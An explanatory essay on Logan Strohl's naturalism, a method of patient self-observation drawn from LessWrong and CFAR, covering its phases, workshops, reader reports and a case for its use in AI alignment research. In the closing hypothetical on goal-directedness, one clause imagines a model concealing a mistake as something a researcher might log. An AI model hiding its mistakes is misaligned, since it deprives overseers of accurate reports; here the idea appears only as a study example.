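# Logan Strohl's naturalism and its place in rationalist culture and AI alignment

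## What naturalism is and what it takes from the Sequences and CFAR

Naturalism, as the writer and rationality teacher Logan Strohl uses the word, is a method of studying a question through sustained attention to relevant experiences in daily life. For example, someone who wants to understand their own confusion learns to notice when they are confused, and keeps doing so for months before settling on a theory of what confusion is. Strohl developed the method within the community around LessWrong, an online forum about how to think more accurately, and published most of it there. In the comments on the essay *Naturalism* (2022), Strohl says the work is "eventually, probably" aimed at AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

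Strohl took the word "naturalism" from natural history, the practice of learning about animals and plants by observing them where they live. This is different from the philosophical position that nothing supernatural exists, which is what most LessWrong readers know as naturalism. In Strohl's telling, Darwin, Audubon and Goodall did little experimenting. They travelled to the animals, watched very carefully and wrote down what they saw. Strohl's method applies that approach to a person's own experience. Strohl thinks early phenomenologists such as Husserl and Heidegger, philosophers who studied experience from the inside, tended to pin experiences down for examination in deep meditation or thought experiments. A naturalist in Strohl's sense tries to observe experiences where they normally occur, perhaps during an argument with a colleague or a walk to the shops.

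One reader, still confused after several of the essays, gave a couple of them to ChatGPT and asked which naturalism they were about. Strohl has since called the name a poor choice and may drop it. LessWrong's tag page, *Naturalism*, lists a 2025 essay on machine consciousness among Strohl's posts, apparently because of the same confusion.

Strohl had a reason for the choice, though. Strohl grew up hunting mushrooms, finding newts under logs and sketching the paths of Jupiter's moons, and thinks it is very hard to get away with making things up about newts. Someone who invents an interpretation of an operatic overture may never find out that it is wrong, but someone who invents claims about newts and then makes an honest effort to study one soon will. Strohl wants the same discipline in programming and even in opera, but recommends learning it first on things that people did not design.

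### The summary sentence

Strohl summarizes the method in one sentence: "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." Duncan Sabien, another writer on rationality, had insisted on a single short sentence. Strohl's *Intro to Naturalism* (2022), a series of eight short essays, goes through it term by term. As Strohl says at the start, the series offers no evidence for the sentence and answers no objections, so it is best read as an explanation of what the words mean.

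"Knowing" means something like deep mastery, which combines familiarity, facts, predictive models and practical skill. Strohl illustrates this with water and driving. Nearly everyone is familiar with the water from a kitchen tap, and many people know the temperature at which it boils. Explaining how a water mill grinds grain takes a model of how water behaves, and swimming takes practical skill that merges knowledge of water with knowledge of one's own body. An American who does most of the household's driving has plausibly spent over three thousand hours behind the wheel in ten years, and signals a turn mid-conversation without deciding to.

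One reader noticed that if deep mastery takes patient and direct observation, and most American drivers have deep mastery, then most American drivers must already have observed driving patiently and directly. Perhaps ordinary practice with feedback counts as such observation. That seems the fairer reading, but it makes the claim easy to accept and means it has little to do with Strohl's method in particular. If ordinary practice doesn't count, Strohl's own example of drivers is evidence against the claim.

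"Territory" is the world as it is, as opposed to the "map", a person's beliefs and concepts about it. Strohl's *The Territory* (2022) opens with Strohl lost on a hike in a national park, repeatedly consulting a paper map held at eye level and trying to stay inside the printed line marked "Canyon Trail". Then Strohl happened to lower the map, saw a creek to the left and a steep hill ahead, and realised that the blue squiggle was a drawing of the creek and the close-set contour lines a drawing of the hill. After that Strohl mostly looked at the land, used the map to predict what would come next, and soon found the car. Strohl then defines territory as whatever consists of something other than one's own perceptions and interpretations, and resists one's expectations by its own rules.

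Under this definition, a person's own mind is part of the territory, since people are often wrong about what they feel or why they act. Strohl thinks mathematics is part of the territory too. When a reader asked whether a mathematician at work is only staring at a map, Strohl answered that anyone really doing mathematics is pressing up against something that pushes back. Strohl also suspects that the distinction between map and territory is a kind of "cognitive first aid", which helps people engage with things differently but isn't much of a final theory.

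Strohl compares concepts to constellations. The Great Bear is a picture that people have drawn over real stars, which is easy to remember because the picture looks so little like the stars. This is much harder to remember with a concept like "eraser", which resembles the object closely enough to hide whatever it leaves out. Strohl still wants to keep concepts, which are good enough for most purposes, and counts "naturalism" itself as a constellation. The aim is to know, at a given moment, whether one is dealing with a thing itself or with a concept of it.

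"Observation", then, is contact with the stars. Strohl borrows Sherlock Holmes's complaint that Watson has seen the stairs to their rooms hundreds of times but cannot say how many there are. Someone who notices a smile at a party is observing, but if they spend the following week working out what it meant, that analysis takes place entirely inside the map.

Contact can be more or less direct. Strohl grants that nobody has unmediated experience of the world, and judges directness by how easily a person would find out if an expectation were wrong. For years Strohl believed that cats love fresh chicken, and several websites agreed, but Strohl's new kitten spat it out. Reading about cats in general could hardly have shown Strohl that this one would reject chicken, but offering it some did so at once. For contact to be direct, the thing has to be present, the person has to give it more than slight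 attention, and expectation must not drown out sensation.

Strohl illustrates that last condition with the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines lie across a drawing of converging railway tracks and the upper one looks longer. Strohl treats the apparent difference as an interpretation added to the raw sensation, and the equal lengths as what a viewer sees without that interpretation. A reader objected that the raw experience is of a longer line, and that the equality is a conclusion from geometry and theories of vision. The objection is fair, and it suggests that introspection alone can't always settle which layer is the raw one. Strohl's later wording handles the objection better. In that version, nobody observes the world apart from their own reactions to it, but people don't always know that they are observing their reactions.

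### Patience

Strohl puts the most weight on "patient". In Strohl's *Patient Observation* (2022) the word covers tenacity, openness and thoroughness.

Tenacity is the ability to keep making small, consistent efforts. Strohl compares it to training for a marathon rather than running the race. On most days the runner covers a comfortable distance at a comfortable speed, and the hard part is doing it again the next day, for months. Naturalism takes the same persistence, because contact with the territory lapses unless a person keeps going back.

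Openness is the ability to observe without being desperate for an answer. A woman whom Strohl calls Crystal feared that she was a narcissist and wanted to know what to do about it. Strohl advised her to set that question aside for at least three months. She had planned to look for evidence for and against narcissism, which assumed that "narcissism" was the right concept. Strohl suggested that she write down the moments in her week that seemed connected to the worry, along with what was happening around her and in her head, and only then ask what those moments had in common. The advice rests on Strohl's conjecture that when a problem has lasted most of someone's life, their way of conceiving it is probably wrong or incomplete. Strohl accepts that looking for a yes or a no is often the right approach, namely when a person has good reason to think they already mostly understand the situation.

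A whole field can be in Crystal's position. Philosophers of science call a field pre-paradigmatic when the people working in it do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of progress. A researcher in such a field who only fills in the details of an inherited concept may be refining the wrong one, so naturalism might be useful there.

Thoroughness is observation that continues after a thing has become familiar. Strohl compares it to turning a puzzle box around in one's hands. A person can see at most three faces of a cube from one position, however sharp their eyes, so to see the others they have to turn the cube or move around it. Strohl calls the mental version of this movement "perceptual dexterity" and practises it with odd questions, such as what sort of boat a problem would be if it were a boat.

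Strohl has since admitted to not understanding patience clearly enough when writing the essay, and thinks "patience" may be the wrong word. Strohl believes a better account would also have to give proper weight to efficiency, decisiveness and rapid iteration, which patience seems to threaten.

### What comes from the Sequences

Much of this vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose essays are the founding texts of LessWrong. He published the essays, known as the Sequences, as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. The edited version came out as an ebook in 2015. The LessWrong wiki entry *Rationality*, by Bensinger and colleagues, describes the ebook as a long introduction to the ideas behind the forum and several organisations close to it.

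The phrase "the map is not the territory" is older than the Sequences. In a later essay, *Skill* (2012), Yudkowsky credits it to Alfred Korzybski and recalls absorbing it as a boy from A. E. van Vogt's science fiction. He then asks when it helps to think about the distinction. In one example, a driver half suspects a wrong turn but would rather not know, because the way back is forty miles. Yudkowsky suggests picturing the world in which the car is going the wrong way and the driver carries on regardless. The exercise guards against wishful thinking about a belief the driver already holds. Strohl has a little different aim, to gather impressions before a belief has formed or after it has gone stale.

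Yudkowsky's *Original Seeing* (2007) is the nearer ancestor for that. It is almost entirely a passage from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, to which Yudkowsky adds a two-sentence introduction but no exercise. In the passage, a student has to write a five-hundred-word essay about the United States and cannot think of anything to say, even when the topic is narrowed to Bozeman and then to its main street. Her teacher tells her to write about the front of the Opera House, starting with the upper left-hand brick, and she comes back with five thousand words. Pirsig thinks she had been stuck because she was trying to repeat things she had heard, and nobody had ever told her anything about that brick.

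Strohl began to study original seeing under that name in 2018, starting with the small metal pin that opens the SIM card tray of a phone. Strohl wrote down each perception of the pin, tried to name the interpretation mixed into it, and loosened that interpretation by considering alternatives. For example, what looked like a shadow might be a patch of dark ink on a flat surface, and a tool for phones might equally be used to plant snapdragon seeds. Some of Strohl's predictions failed, such as that the pin would taste sharp and metallic. Strohl reports that by the end, the word "territory" no longer meant something like a much bigger and more complicated map.

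The habit of noticing confusion comes from Yudkowsky's *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007). Someone in a chat room told Yudkowsky that a friend had called an ambulance for sudden chest pains, and the paramedics had said it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky found this odd, since he believed ambulance crews always took such patients to the hospital. But he remembered doctors being calm about alarming symptoms and talked himself into accepting the story. The friend had made it up. Yudkowsky had felt that his explanation was "a little forced" but ignored the feeling. He calls that feeling one of the most important a truthseeker can have, and complains that it comes as a quiet strain when it ought to be a siren.

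Yudkowsky tells his readers to heed that strain. He mostly leaves open how a person gets better at detecting it, and he came to see this as a general fault. In the 2015 preface to *Rationality*, he says his largest mistake was not realising that the hard part of learning this way of thinking was working out how to practise it. Strohl traces naturalism to a similar question, asked in 2013, about what the existing art of rationality was missing. Strohl's answer is a routine of observation. A student who picks confusion as a topic spends about three months building habits of noticing it, which are meant to continue indefinitely.

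### CFAR and the bag of tricks

In the same preface, Yudkowsky wrote that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was working to repair his mistake. CFAR is a Californian organisation that teaches thinking skills through exercises and workshops, and Strohl used to work with it. Like naturalism, CFAR draws on Yudkowsky's essay on confusion. CFAR's *elementary skills my dear rationalist* (2013) quotes the essay and warns that a false belief can keep misleading someone who never notices anything wrong.

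The format is where they part. For its workshop of 30 September to 4 October 2026 in the San Francisco Bay Area, CFAR advertised about four and a half days on site, as at two workshops it had run in late 2025 and early 2026. The first half was to consist mostly of classes on named techniques, many of them from the traditional curriculum:

- TAPs, or trigger-action plans, tie a chosen action to a specific cue.
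- Inner Simulator has people imagine a plan being carried out and consult their gut sense of what would happen.
- In Goal Factoring, a person splits an activity into the goals it serves and looks for better ways to reach each one.
- Resolve Cycles are short timed bursts of trying to solve a problem outright.

CFAR was also adding new material, and said it wanted the event to feel like a small convention for rationalist hobbyists.

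Strohl writes that direct observation without patience yields "something like a bag of tricks". In Strohl's view the tricks are valuable, but people use them when it is convenient and enjoyable, not when they most need them. Strohl doesn't direct the remark at CFAR, and CFAR sets aside the second half of its workshop for fitting the new skills into everyday life. Still, a few days of classes can only begin a habit, while Strohl's entire programme is devoted to building one.

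Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, devised Focusing as a way of attending to a vague bodily sense of a problem and trying out words until some fit. Strohl thinks its great merit is that it keeps people in contact with the territory, in this case their own feelings. Strohl conjectures that many people take "map" to mean whatever is inside the head and "territory" to mean whatever is outside, and so stop checking their beliefs when they turn to their own minds. Focusing lets them check their words against the feeling, since a wrong word feels wrong. Naturalism involves similar attention, spread over weeks of ordinary life.

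### The writings

Strohl published the most abstract material first and the demonstrations last, an order Strohl considers wrong for readers but the only manageable one. *Intro to Naturalism* appeared in February 2022, and *How To Observe Abstract Objects* (2022), a long post of exercises, followed that September. *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, from April and May 2023, sets out the procedure. *The Sense Of Physical Necessity* (2024) documents one complete study and is meant to be consulted like a user manual. Strohl has also planned a synthesis, perhaps a book, which had no title or funding when Strohl described it. Strohl's latest post on LessWrong's tag page dates from March 2024.

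## How a naturalist study is done and taught

In *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, Strohl divides a study into a preparatory stage and four phases. The student finds a question, works out which experiences bear on it, learns to observe those experiences closely, and then learns to catch every one of them. In the last phase, which is optional, the student tries responding to them differently. Strohl almost never goes straight through the phases, and returns to the first at least once in every study.

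Students attend to their own experience even when the topic is something outside them. Strohl explains this with the example of a straw in a glass of water. Someone seeing the straw for the first time could ask why straws bend in water, or why straws in water look bent to them. The second question leads more quickly to the behaviour of light, because it doesn't assume that the straw itself bends. Strohl thinks most things are a little like the straw, and that such cases are much more common in rationality than in other subjects.

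### Choosing a question

The student needs some curiosity about a topic and some practice at original seeing. In *Getting Started With Naturalism* (2023), Strohl describes several ways to gain both. The most thorough is called Catching the Spark. The student writes down their intuitions about the topic as short "stories", rearranges the parts of those stories to find new angles, and ends with a "quest", a question that will guide the study.

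Strohl usually begins with a log instead. For a week, the student makes a short note of anything that seems related to the topic, and then looks for what stands out. Someone interested in parenting might note that a mother on the tram told her crying child to stop. People who aren't used to noticing things can first spend a week noticing something harmless, such as smells or yellow cars.

This stage goes wrong when a student is desperate to make a problem go away, because the method usually needs curiosity to be the stronger motive. Strohl also admits that Catching the Spark can be a slog to do alone. A student who already knows exactly what they want to study and isn't deeply confused about it can skip the stage.

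### Locating fulcrum experiences

A fulcrum experience is a set of sensations that would change how a person relates to their topic if they observed it closely. When Strohl studied courage, one such experience was fear. Strohl had assumed that courage meant doing frightening things, but after watching fear in detail came to think courage had more to do with where an action comes from and how that fits a person's values.

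To find a fulcrum experience, the student asks where the relevant data would be. For a study of the Indiana dialect, it would be in conversations in Indiana. The place to look is less obvious for a question like "what leads me to form beliefs, other than trying to guess the truth?", so Strohl looks for a memory to use as a reference. In one, Strohl failed to get an A on a first logic exam in college, then cried in an empty chapel and decided that philosophy was out of reach. Strohl seemed to be forming beliefs to relieve discomfort. That suggests watching for smaller moments of the same kind, perhaps a feeling of reaching for something or running away from it.

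The student picks one to three such sensations and makes a small gesture, such as a leg tap, whenever one occurs. The tap makes it clear that they have noticed and separates observing from judging, which helps someone studying, for example, how they criticise their partner. If a sensation seems unpromising after a day or two, the student tries another. Students often find themselves tapping for something that "shouldn't count", and Strohl says this frequently matters more than what they had planned to watch. The phase often lasts two to four weeks.

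People can go wrong by confusing the concept with the experience. Strohl thinks *The Nuts and Bolts* left the distinction unclear, and later explained it with an example about newts. A naturalist who wants to find out what is eating the local worms might use a map to reach a breeding pool. The label on the map is a concept, and the feel of water on their legs tells them they have arrived, but the fulcrum experience is the sight of a newt's spots. A person with a faulty concept can still use it to reach the right area, provided they then look around.

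If a topic is painful, Strohl suggests studying its opposite or building a low-stakes "toy" version. For example, Strohl studied failure by watching for small mistakes in the phone game 2048. If an experience is rare, Strohl advises waiting three days in case it is more common than expected, and then looking for milder versions or component parts.

### Getting your eyes on

The name of the second phase comes from morel hunting. Morels are brown, wrinkled mushrooms that look much like the forest floor. A hunter who finds the first one squats and looks at it for a full minute before picking it, and the others then become easier to see.

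Students in a naturalist study take "phenomenological snapshots". When the experience they are studying occurs, they slow down and take in everything they are aware of, including whatever seems irrelevant, and preferably write it down. Strohl aims for three snapshots in a week. The experience has to be the student's own and short enough to notice within about five seconds. "When my mother is frustrated with me" doesn't qualify, because the frustration is hers, but seeing her furrowed brow does.

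*Investigating Fabrication* (2021) describes how Strohl used snapshots to study "fabricated options", choices that a person imagines having but doesn't really have. The study grew out of an essay by Duncan Sabien. Strohl had guessed that the word "just" might be a sign of such options, as in "why can't we all just get along?", and took a snapshot of a related moment on the way to a doctor's appointment. Over the following days, similar moments became easier to catch, including a plan to stay up late and also be well rested.

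The most obvious way to fail is to never notice the experience. Strohl once went three days without a single tap while watching for "a thing I did with my mind" to tolerate an approaching sensation, because the description was too vague. After imagining the moment before switching on a noisy waste disposal unit, Strohl changed the plan to watching for "tensing up and getting ready".

Students in this phase often begin to doubt that their topic exists. Strohl considers this an excellent sign, reasoning that someone whose concepts don't fit the world should expect to be confused when they first look at it directly. That is plausible, but a student who has picked a useless topic would be confused too.

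### Collection and experimentation

In the third phase, which Strohl describes in *Naturalist Collection*, the student trains themselves to notice every instance of the fulcrum experience. People tend to notice an experience first in memory, then as it happens, and eventually just before it happens.

Collection doesn't require paying more attention overall. Strohl conjectures that people can redirect their attention but can hardly increase the total for long without changing their whole way of life. Studying an experience that happens constantly can therefore overwhelm a student, who then has to choose a narrower version of it.

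By the fourth phase, the student can see the experience coming and try doing something else. Strohl tends to agree to requests when overwhelmed, and learned to recognise a feeling of "drifting" that comes just before saying yes. One experiment was to ask for a minute to think and then count fingers. The new action only has to make something unfamiliar happen, whether or not it helps, and Strohl then observes the result as before. After several rounds the old response is no longer automatic. The risk is that the student starts forcing the outcome they originally wanted and stops learning.

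Strohl describes naturalism as preparation for science, because testing a hypothesis is of little use if its concepts are hopelessly confused. One reader objected that everyone starts from observation, and that observation alone often finds weak correlations without showing what causes what. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, answered that people typically observe once, badly, and then keep noticing the stereotype they formed. This seems a good reply to the first point, but it doesn't address the second. A student who skips the optional last phase has only observed, which may not be enough to identify causes.

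### The study of "Hug the Query"

The fullest published example is the eight-part *The Sense Of Physical Necessity*, in which Strohl studies Yudkowsky's essay "Hug the Query". Yudkowsky recommends looking for evidence so close to the question that more distant evidence no longer matters. For example, if the Wright brothers say their plane will fly and a person can follow their calculations, Lord Kelvin's authority shouldn't count for much against them. Strohl's review of *Intro to Naturalism* mentions a study of "Hug the Query", which is very probably this one.

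Strohl found the advice simple and wanted to know why some people follow it without being told. Someone used to creeks will cross one by jumping from stone to stone, because that is the obvious thing to do. Strohl thought it would be superficial to turn the essay into a trigger-action plan.

In Catching the Spark, Strohl arrived at the story "I leave behind distraction when I look toward what is crucial" and the question "What's going on with distraction?" Strohl spent about two weeks on it. In one exercise, Strohl worked on a steam locomotive problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles, while watching for distraction. Most of the time Strohl couldn't tell whether a given moment counted as distraction, and raised the same question in many of the notes from daily life.

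Strohl then tried the opposite, concentration, for a few days. In the first session, Strohl gazed at a candle for an hour. Forcing other thoughts away felt like holding a beach ball underwater, and "relaxing into the flame" worked better. An hour with a mathematics textbook the next day felt more forced. On the third day, Strohl disliked one of the book's definitions and spent the whole hour happily absorbed in trying to write a better one. Strohl found all of this interesting but couldn't tell whether any of it mattered. Strohl later called the switch to concentration "overly mechanical" and attributed it partly to pressure to do something that readers would understand.

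By this time Strohl was tempted to write a few exercises on hugging the query and publish something short. Strohl thinks the skill is simple and such exercises are worthwhile, but distrusted the temptation because it came from a wish to be finished. Strohl put the exercises aside, so the study can't show whether they would have worked as well.

The third topic was the word "crucial". After glancing at a book and feeling that "things turn on this", Strohl began watching for the same feeling elsewhere. In a note from 12 September, Strohl wrote that a proof that 4 is not 0 depended on the words "does not equal". A later note is about a common mistake in proofs, confusing the "if" part of a statement with the "then" part. Strohl snapped a finger to mark the moment and began explaining it, then stopped and recorded the sensations instead. Strohl later picked this note as the best so far.

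Even so, Strohl felt lost after weeks of doubt and gave up in despair, as the title of the fourth part of the series, "Mud and Despair", reflects. Strohl then resumed with a new phrase from Yudkowsky's essay, "closeness to the issue", which is also the title of *Closeness To the Issue* (2024), and settled on a sensation called "chest luster". For the collection phase, Strohl dropped the concepts and watched only for this sensation. The main insight came before Strohl began experimenting.

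Strohl concluded that Yudkowsky had solved a slightly different problem from the one most readers have. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns people not to stray from their sense of what causes what, but Strohl hadn't been aware of having such a sense. Strohl illustrates it with a cat pushing a glass of water off a shelf above a keyboard. Anyone watching can feel that the water will land on the keyboard, because nothing is in the way. Strohl now thinks hugging the query means following this feeling towards whatever one cares about. A person who had this feeling while reading the Wright brothers' equations would be more likely to try explaining them to Kelvin than to defer to him.

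Strohl describes the change as a new awareness of something previously unnoticed. Strohl doesn't report in the conclusion that their predictions improved, and a person can feel that something is inevitable and be wrong. Strohl warns that the concepts are still being developed and the framing is probably flawed, but stands by the broad outline of the process. Strohl also counts every loop as a success, including distraction and concentration, because each gave practice in observing, though it is hard to see how a loop could fail by that standard.

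### One-to-one teaching

Strohl tells new students almost none of the theory. As *Patient Observation* explains, a student who chooses to study confusion taps their leg each time they notice it and writes a few words about it every day. They also predict what sort of situation they will be confused in and how they will know it, and compare these predictions with what they observe.

At their meetings, Strohl and the student discuss how the past week's practice went, which parts were too demanding to keep up, and how the student could slow down. The meetings continue for about three months, until the student no longer needs Strohl to ask these questions. Strohl says the approach relies on the student's trust, and that holding back the theory might be a mistake.

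By April 2023, "several people" had completed the curriculum and many more had tried parts of it, according to *Introducing the Nuts and Bolts Of Naturalism* (2023). Strohl calls the written version a very detailed syllabus, and compares learning from it alone to learning the violin from a book. Strohl advises people who want to try anyway to read all of it first and preferably find a friend to meet with. In *Look At What's In Front Of You* (2023), Strohl says the curriculum has been adapted to "the unusual class of people willing to work with me", so it may not suit others as well.

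### The workshop and the course

*How To Observe Abstract Objects* is a written workshop that takes about an hour with breaks. Strohl designed the first part as a CFAR class around 2018.

In Phase One, which takes about twenty minutes, the participant observes an object they can hold. They spend five minutes tapping their leg each time they notice something new, list the strategies that produced taps, think of strategies they neglected, and observe for another five minutes. Strohl demonstrates with a pair of scissors. The observations in the first round are mostly about how the scissors look, while those in the second include the taste of the handles and the thud that travels through the metal when the scissors close.

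In Phase Two, the participant makes an abstract object "more present". Strohl chose quantification, in the everyday sense of counting, measuring and estimating, and used a kitchen scale to do this. The participant also looks for a felt sense of the object by reversing Focusing, starting with a concept and looking for the bodily sense that goes with it. In Phase Three they observe the object, again tapping whenever they notice anything new. Strohl made piles of five things and piles of three, and eventually had what felt like an epiphany that five is more than three.

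Participants can't keep an abstract object in view as they could a pair of scissors, so they often wonder whether they are observing the right thing. Strohl suggests returning to the concept repeatedly, looking for patterns in what it brings up, and moving towards whatever feels more "real". The last suggestion depends heavily on the participant's ability to tell that feeling from others, such as enjoyment, which Strohl says takes practice.

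Strohl had used the first phase with about 75 people and the later phases with about 20, and considers the later phases much more experimental. Strohl had never run the full workshop the same way twice. Asked about bad reactions, Strohl estimated that three to five of the 75 seemed to rely on not looking at things too closely. Strohl speculates that many such people are autistic and cope with a flood of sensation by ignoring nearly all of it. Strohl hasn't seen the exercise do lasting damage, but tells anyone who hates it to stop.

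There is also a free month-long course, "Original Seeing With a Focus On Life", in which students practise on plants, animals and other things in nature before taking on a question that matters to them. Strohl wishes everyone would start there and compares it to learning to lift with light weights.

### What students and users have said

Strohl's students have said little in public about the course, and most of what is available was relayed by Strohl. One said at the end of the course, "I feel like I have skills I didn't before", and felt able to construct new exercises. Another compared the first phase of an unpleasant study to working conditioner through matted hair when part of them wanted to cut it all off. A LessWrong reviewer who had attended a short workshop praised *The Nuts and Bolts* as a rare attempt to teach people to change their basic concepts deliberately, but had not yet read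 all of it.

Other people have tried the material by themselves:

- Louis, who had just finished a PhD, wrote that a few weeks of putting words to feelings and surroundings had made the days more enjoyable.
- Someone who did the workshop exercises had "some good, novel thoughts", but wasn't sure that an hour of ordinary thinking would have produced fewer.
- Someone who examined a pen realised that most of the strategies they had avoided would have damaged it, and wondered how far it is safe to take a concept apart.
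- A reader who followed Strohl's advice on being present during a hug was asked what the hug was for, and told that it was a very good one.
- Someone a few days into the second phase could notice the experience but was struggling to take a proper snapshot.

Raemon has written the most, as both a user and a teacher. He read *Patient Observation* three times and began working on his own patience, but doubted that undirected observation would be worth the time. He also adapted the workshop for an event on solving physics problems, where he wanted to give people interested in research an easier introduction to introspection than Focusing. Participants observed an object and then themselves, but the exercise "fell flat". One participant said the first part felt fake, and another said the whole exercise seemed unrelated to the rest of the day.

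Raemon mostly blamed his own teaching. He had skimmed the instructions and left out the two steps in which participants list their strategies and think of new ones. He had better results later, when he suggested variations to individuals as they seemed relevant. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the exercise as Strohl wrote it, though it suggests that the exercise is easy to teach badly from the text.

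Ordinary readers are divided. One had hoped to use the method in research, but read both series and could find nothing in them beyond "I pay attention and notice things". Strohl replied that the essays are about how to choose which things to notice, and when. A second reader found the posts hard to follow and sometimes off-putting, but could see that others valued them. Sabien defended *The Nuts and Bolts* in the comments, but he also edits Strohl's illustrations, so he is better counted as a collaborator than as an ordinary reader. A test reader commented on a confusing opening sentence in a draft, but not on trying the method.

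About nine people have given first-hand reports of naturalist study, not counting collaborators, test readers and people who only read the essays. Most of the reports are a few sentences long, and none describes a complete study. None of these people mentions working on AI alignment.

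## The case that patient observation helps alignment research

Without such reports, the case for using naturalism in alignment research rests on an argument about what young fields are like. A paper in computational complexity theory usually proves one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a lower bound on the number of steps a problem takes, and anyone with basic training can tell what it adds. Conceptual alignment research has far fewer familiar kinds of result. People working on it often disagree about what a question means, and so about what would count as an answer.

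Confusion in a young field doesn't by itself justify any particular method. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* raises the concern that the word "pre-paradigmatic" makes people picture researchers who "just sit around being confused for years", and that people often dismiss attempts to found a field as armchair philosophy. Months of patient observation could easily get the same reaction, so a defender of naturalism has to explain why observation would reduce the confusion.

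Strohl and one of Strohl's funders have each supplied parts of an explanation. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. In a young field, the concepts that researchers have are often wrong. This premise is a reconstruction from remarks by Strohl and the funder.
2. An inquiry steered by a wrong concept mostly finds what the inquirer was already looking for. This is Strohl's claim.
3. Sustained observation can show what the concept hides. This is also Strohl's claim.
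4. So training in observation could help researchers who are stuck. The funder says this most directly, and Strohl shares the hope.

The premise about young fields is a reconstruction, since neither Strohl nor the funder quite states it. In the essay *Catching the Spark*, Strohl presents naturalism as a way to make progress "where your existing concepts are leading you astray", and says that curiosity can sustain a line of research even when nobody knows how to think about the problems. The funder is the Long-Term Future Fund, a part of the effective altruism movement that pays for work meant to protect humanity's long-term future. In *May 2021* (2021), its report on 27 grants, fund manager Oliver Habryka writes that people thinking about alignment often find the open problems far too big and ill-defined to make progress on, and that many established fields seem to have started out this way.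 But a problem can be ill-defined because researchers have no concept for it yet, rather than a wrong one.

Strohl gives an example of how a concept can hide things. As a child, Strohl had been singing the alphabet song for a year or two and believed that one of the letters was called "elemeno". Strohl asked the teacher which letter it was, and could make no sense of the answer. Strohl thinks that any concept a person has rehearsed many times tends to feel like a single thing that couldn't be otherwise. Writers miss typos for a similar reason. When they reread their own essays, they see what they meant to write, and may have to do something odd, such as reading backwards, to see what is on the page.

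Strohl's remedy in that essay is to write down every assumption behind a belief, even the obvious ones. After using the Pythagorean theorem to size a greenhouse cover, Strohl wanted "mastery over the relative arrangements of physical properties", and listed about twenty assumptions in that phrase. One was that Strohl was interested in physical properties, which may have been wrong, since circles don't seem to be physical.

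The alphabet and the typos are easy cases because a teacher or a proofreader already knows the right answer. A researcher in a young field has no one who can point out the equivalent mistake, so a method for noticing it unaided is more valuable there, if it works.

### Certainty seeking and exploratory investigation

In *Patient Observation*, Strohl uses the conversation with Crystal, the woman who feared she was a narcissist, to explain how a concept steers an inquiry. When Strohl suggested spending three months on what was actually happening before asking what to do about it, Crystal said this seemed smart. But she thought it would be more comfortable to know she was a narcissist than to be uncertain for that long. Strohl guessed that Crystal would act differently depending on the answer and didn't know how to act without one, and Crystal agreed.

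She then asked what it means for a concept to drive an investigation, and Strohl answered with the example of someone worried about being a narcissist. If the concept drives the investigation, the person asks how they would know if they were a narcissist, what would count as evidence for or against it, and how they might test alternative hypotheses. "That sounds like me," Crystal replied. Someone who isn't driven by the concept asks what the worry feels like and what seems to be at stake. After a week of notes, they ask which part of their experience seems most closely tied to what they care about.

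Crystal's questions include a search for disconfirming evidence, which most LessWrong readers would consider good practice. But a person could answer all of them carefully without asking whether "narcissism" was a useful way to describe the trouble. Strohl calls Crystal's approach "certainty seeking" and the alternative "exploratory investigation".

Strohl grants that certainty seeking is often the right approach, since someone who only needs to fill in some details would waste time by exploring. In Strohl's view, nearly all truth-seeking benefits from moving back and forth between certainty seeking and exploration. But when people are impatient, they want to complete the sketch they already have and be done, so they mainly find whatever they had decided to look for.

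This concession is sensible, but it makes the argument harder to apply. A researcher has to judge whether they already mostly understand their problem, and someone with a familiar but wrong concept will probably think they do. Strohl's warning sign for a personal problem is that it has lasted most of someone's life. A comparable sign for a research field might be a question that has stayed open for years while people still disagree about what would count as progress.

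Strohl doesn't report what Crystal did next or what she found, so the conversation illustrates the distinction but isn't evidence that exploring worked better for her.

Exploratory investigation still involves choosing where to look. Strohl once saw a raven roll over in the air during a country walk, after stopping to smell flowers and look at the underside of a leaf. Strohl thinks that if the walk had been meant to settle whether the local ravens could do this, the ravens that weren't flying would have been frustrating, and the roll would have felt like the end of something. Strohl recommends putting most of one's purpose into choosing the place, then staying open to whatever happens there. Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, liked the story but couldn't think of anything similar that would help him. An alignment researcher would have the same difficulty, since the method depends on having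 some idea of where the useful surprises are.

### An illustration: goal-directedness

The distinction can be applied to goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around achieving a goal. Alignment researchers care about goal-directedness because many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on the premise that the AI pursues goals. The following illustration is hypothetical and does not come from Strohl.

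A researcher seeking certainty asks whether a model is goal-directed. They choose a definition, perhaps that a goal-directed system keeps reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. Then they test the model with obstacles and report a score. This is a good study if the definition is right.

A researcher who is exploring starts by noticing when they feel like using the concept. For a few weeks, whenever they catch themselves thinking that a model "wants" something or is "trying" to do something, they write down what the model had just done and what they expected it to do next. Suppose many of the notes are about a model persisting after a failure, others about it making a long plan, and a few about it concealing a mistake. These might turn out to be separate things that the researcher had been treating as one, like the letters in "elemeno". The researcher could then go back to certainty seeking,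 with a different test for each.

However, the notes would describe the researcher's reactions, and the groups in them might not match any real difference between models. Strohl warns of a similar problem in the workshop on abstract objects, where it is very easy to observe one's concept of a thing instead of the thing. Strohl suggests working more directly with the thing while observing it. Someone who thinks of measurement as precise will find it harder to ignore the guesswork while holding a knife next to a ruler and trying to cut shortbread a third of an inch thick. Similarly, the researcher would take notes while working with actual models, then run experiments to test whether the groups match real differences between the models.

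Literature reviews and attempts at formal definition can also show that a concept is really several. In the same round as Strohl's grant, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research that included trying to formalise goal-directedness. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up that grant, praised Shimi's earlier literature review for sorting the different intuitions behind work on the topic. Gleave thought that slippery language was common in AI safety and often caused confusion. He doubted that anyone would find a universally accepted formal definition, but expected the attempts to reveal hidden assumptions and eventually produce a more precise taxonomy of goal-directedness.

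Naturalism is supposed to bring much the same benefit, but a formal definition has the advantage that other people can check it. Researchers could still combine the two approaches. Someone formalising a concept needs to know which intuitions to capture, and a log of real occasions might include some that the literature has missed.

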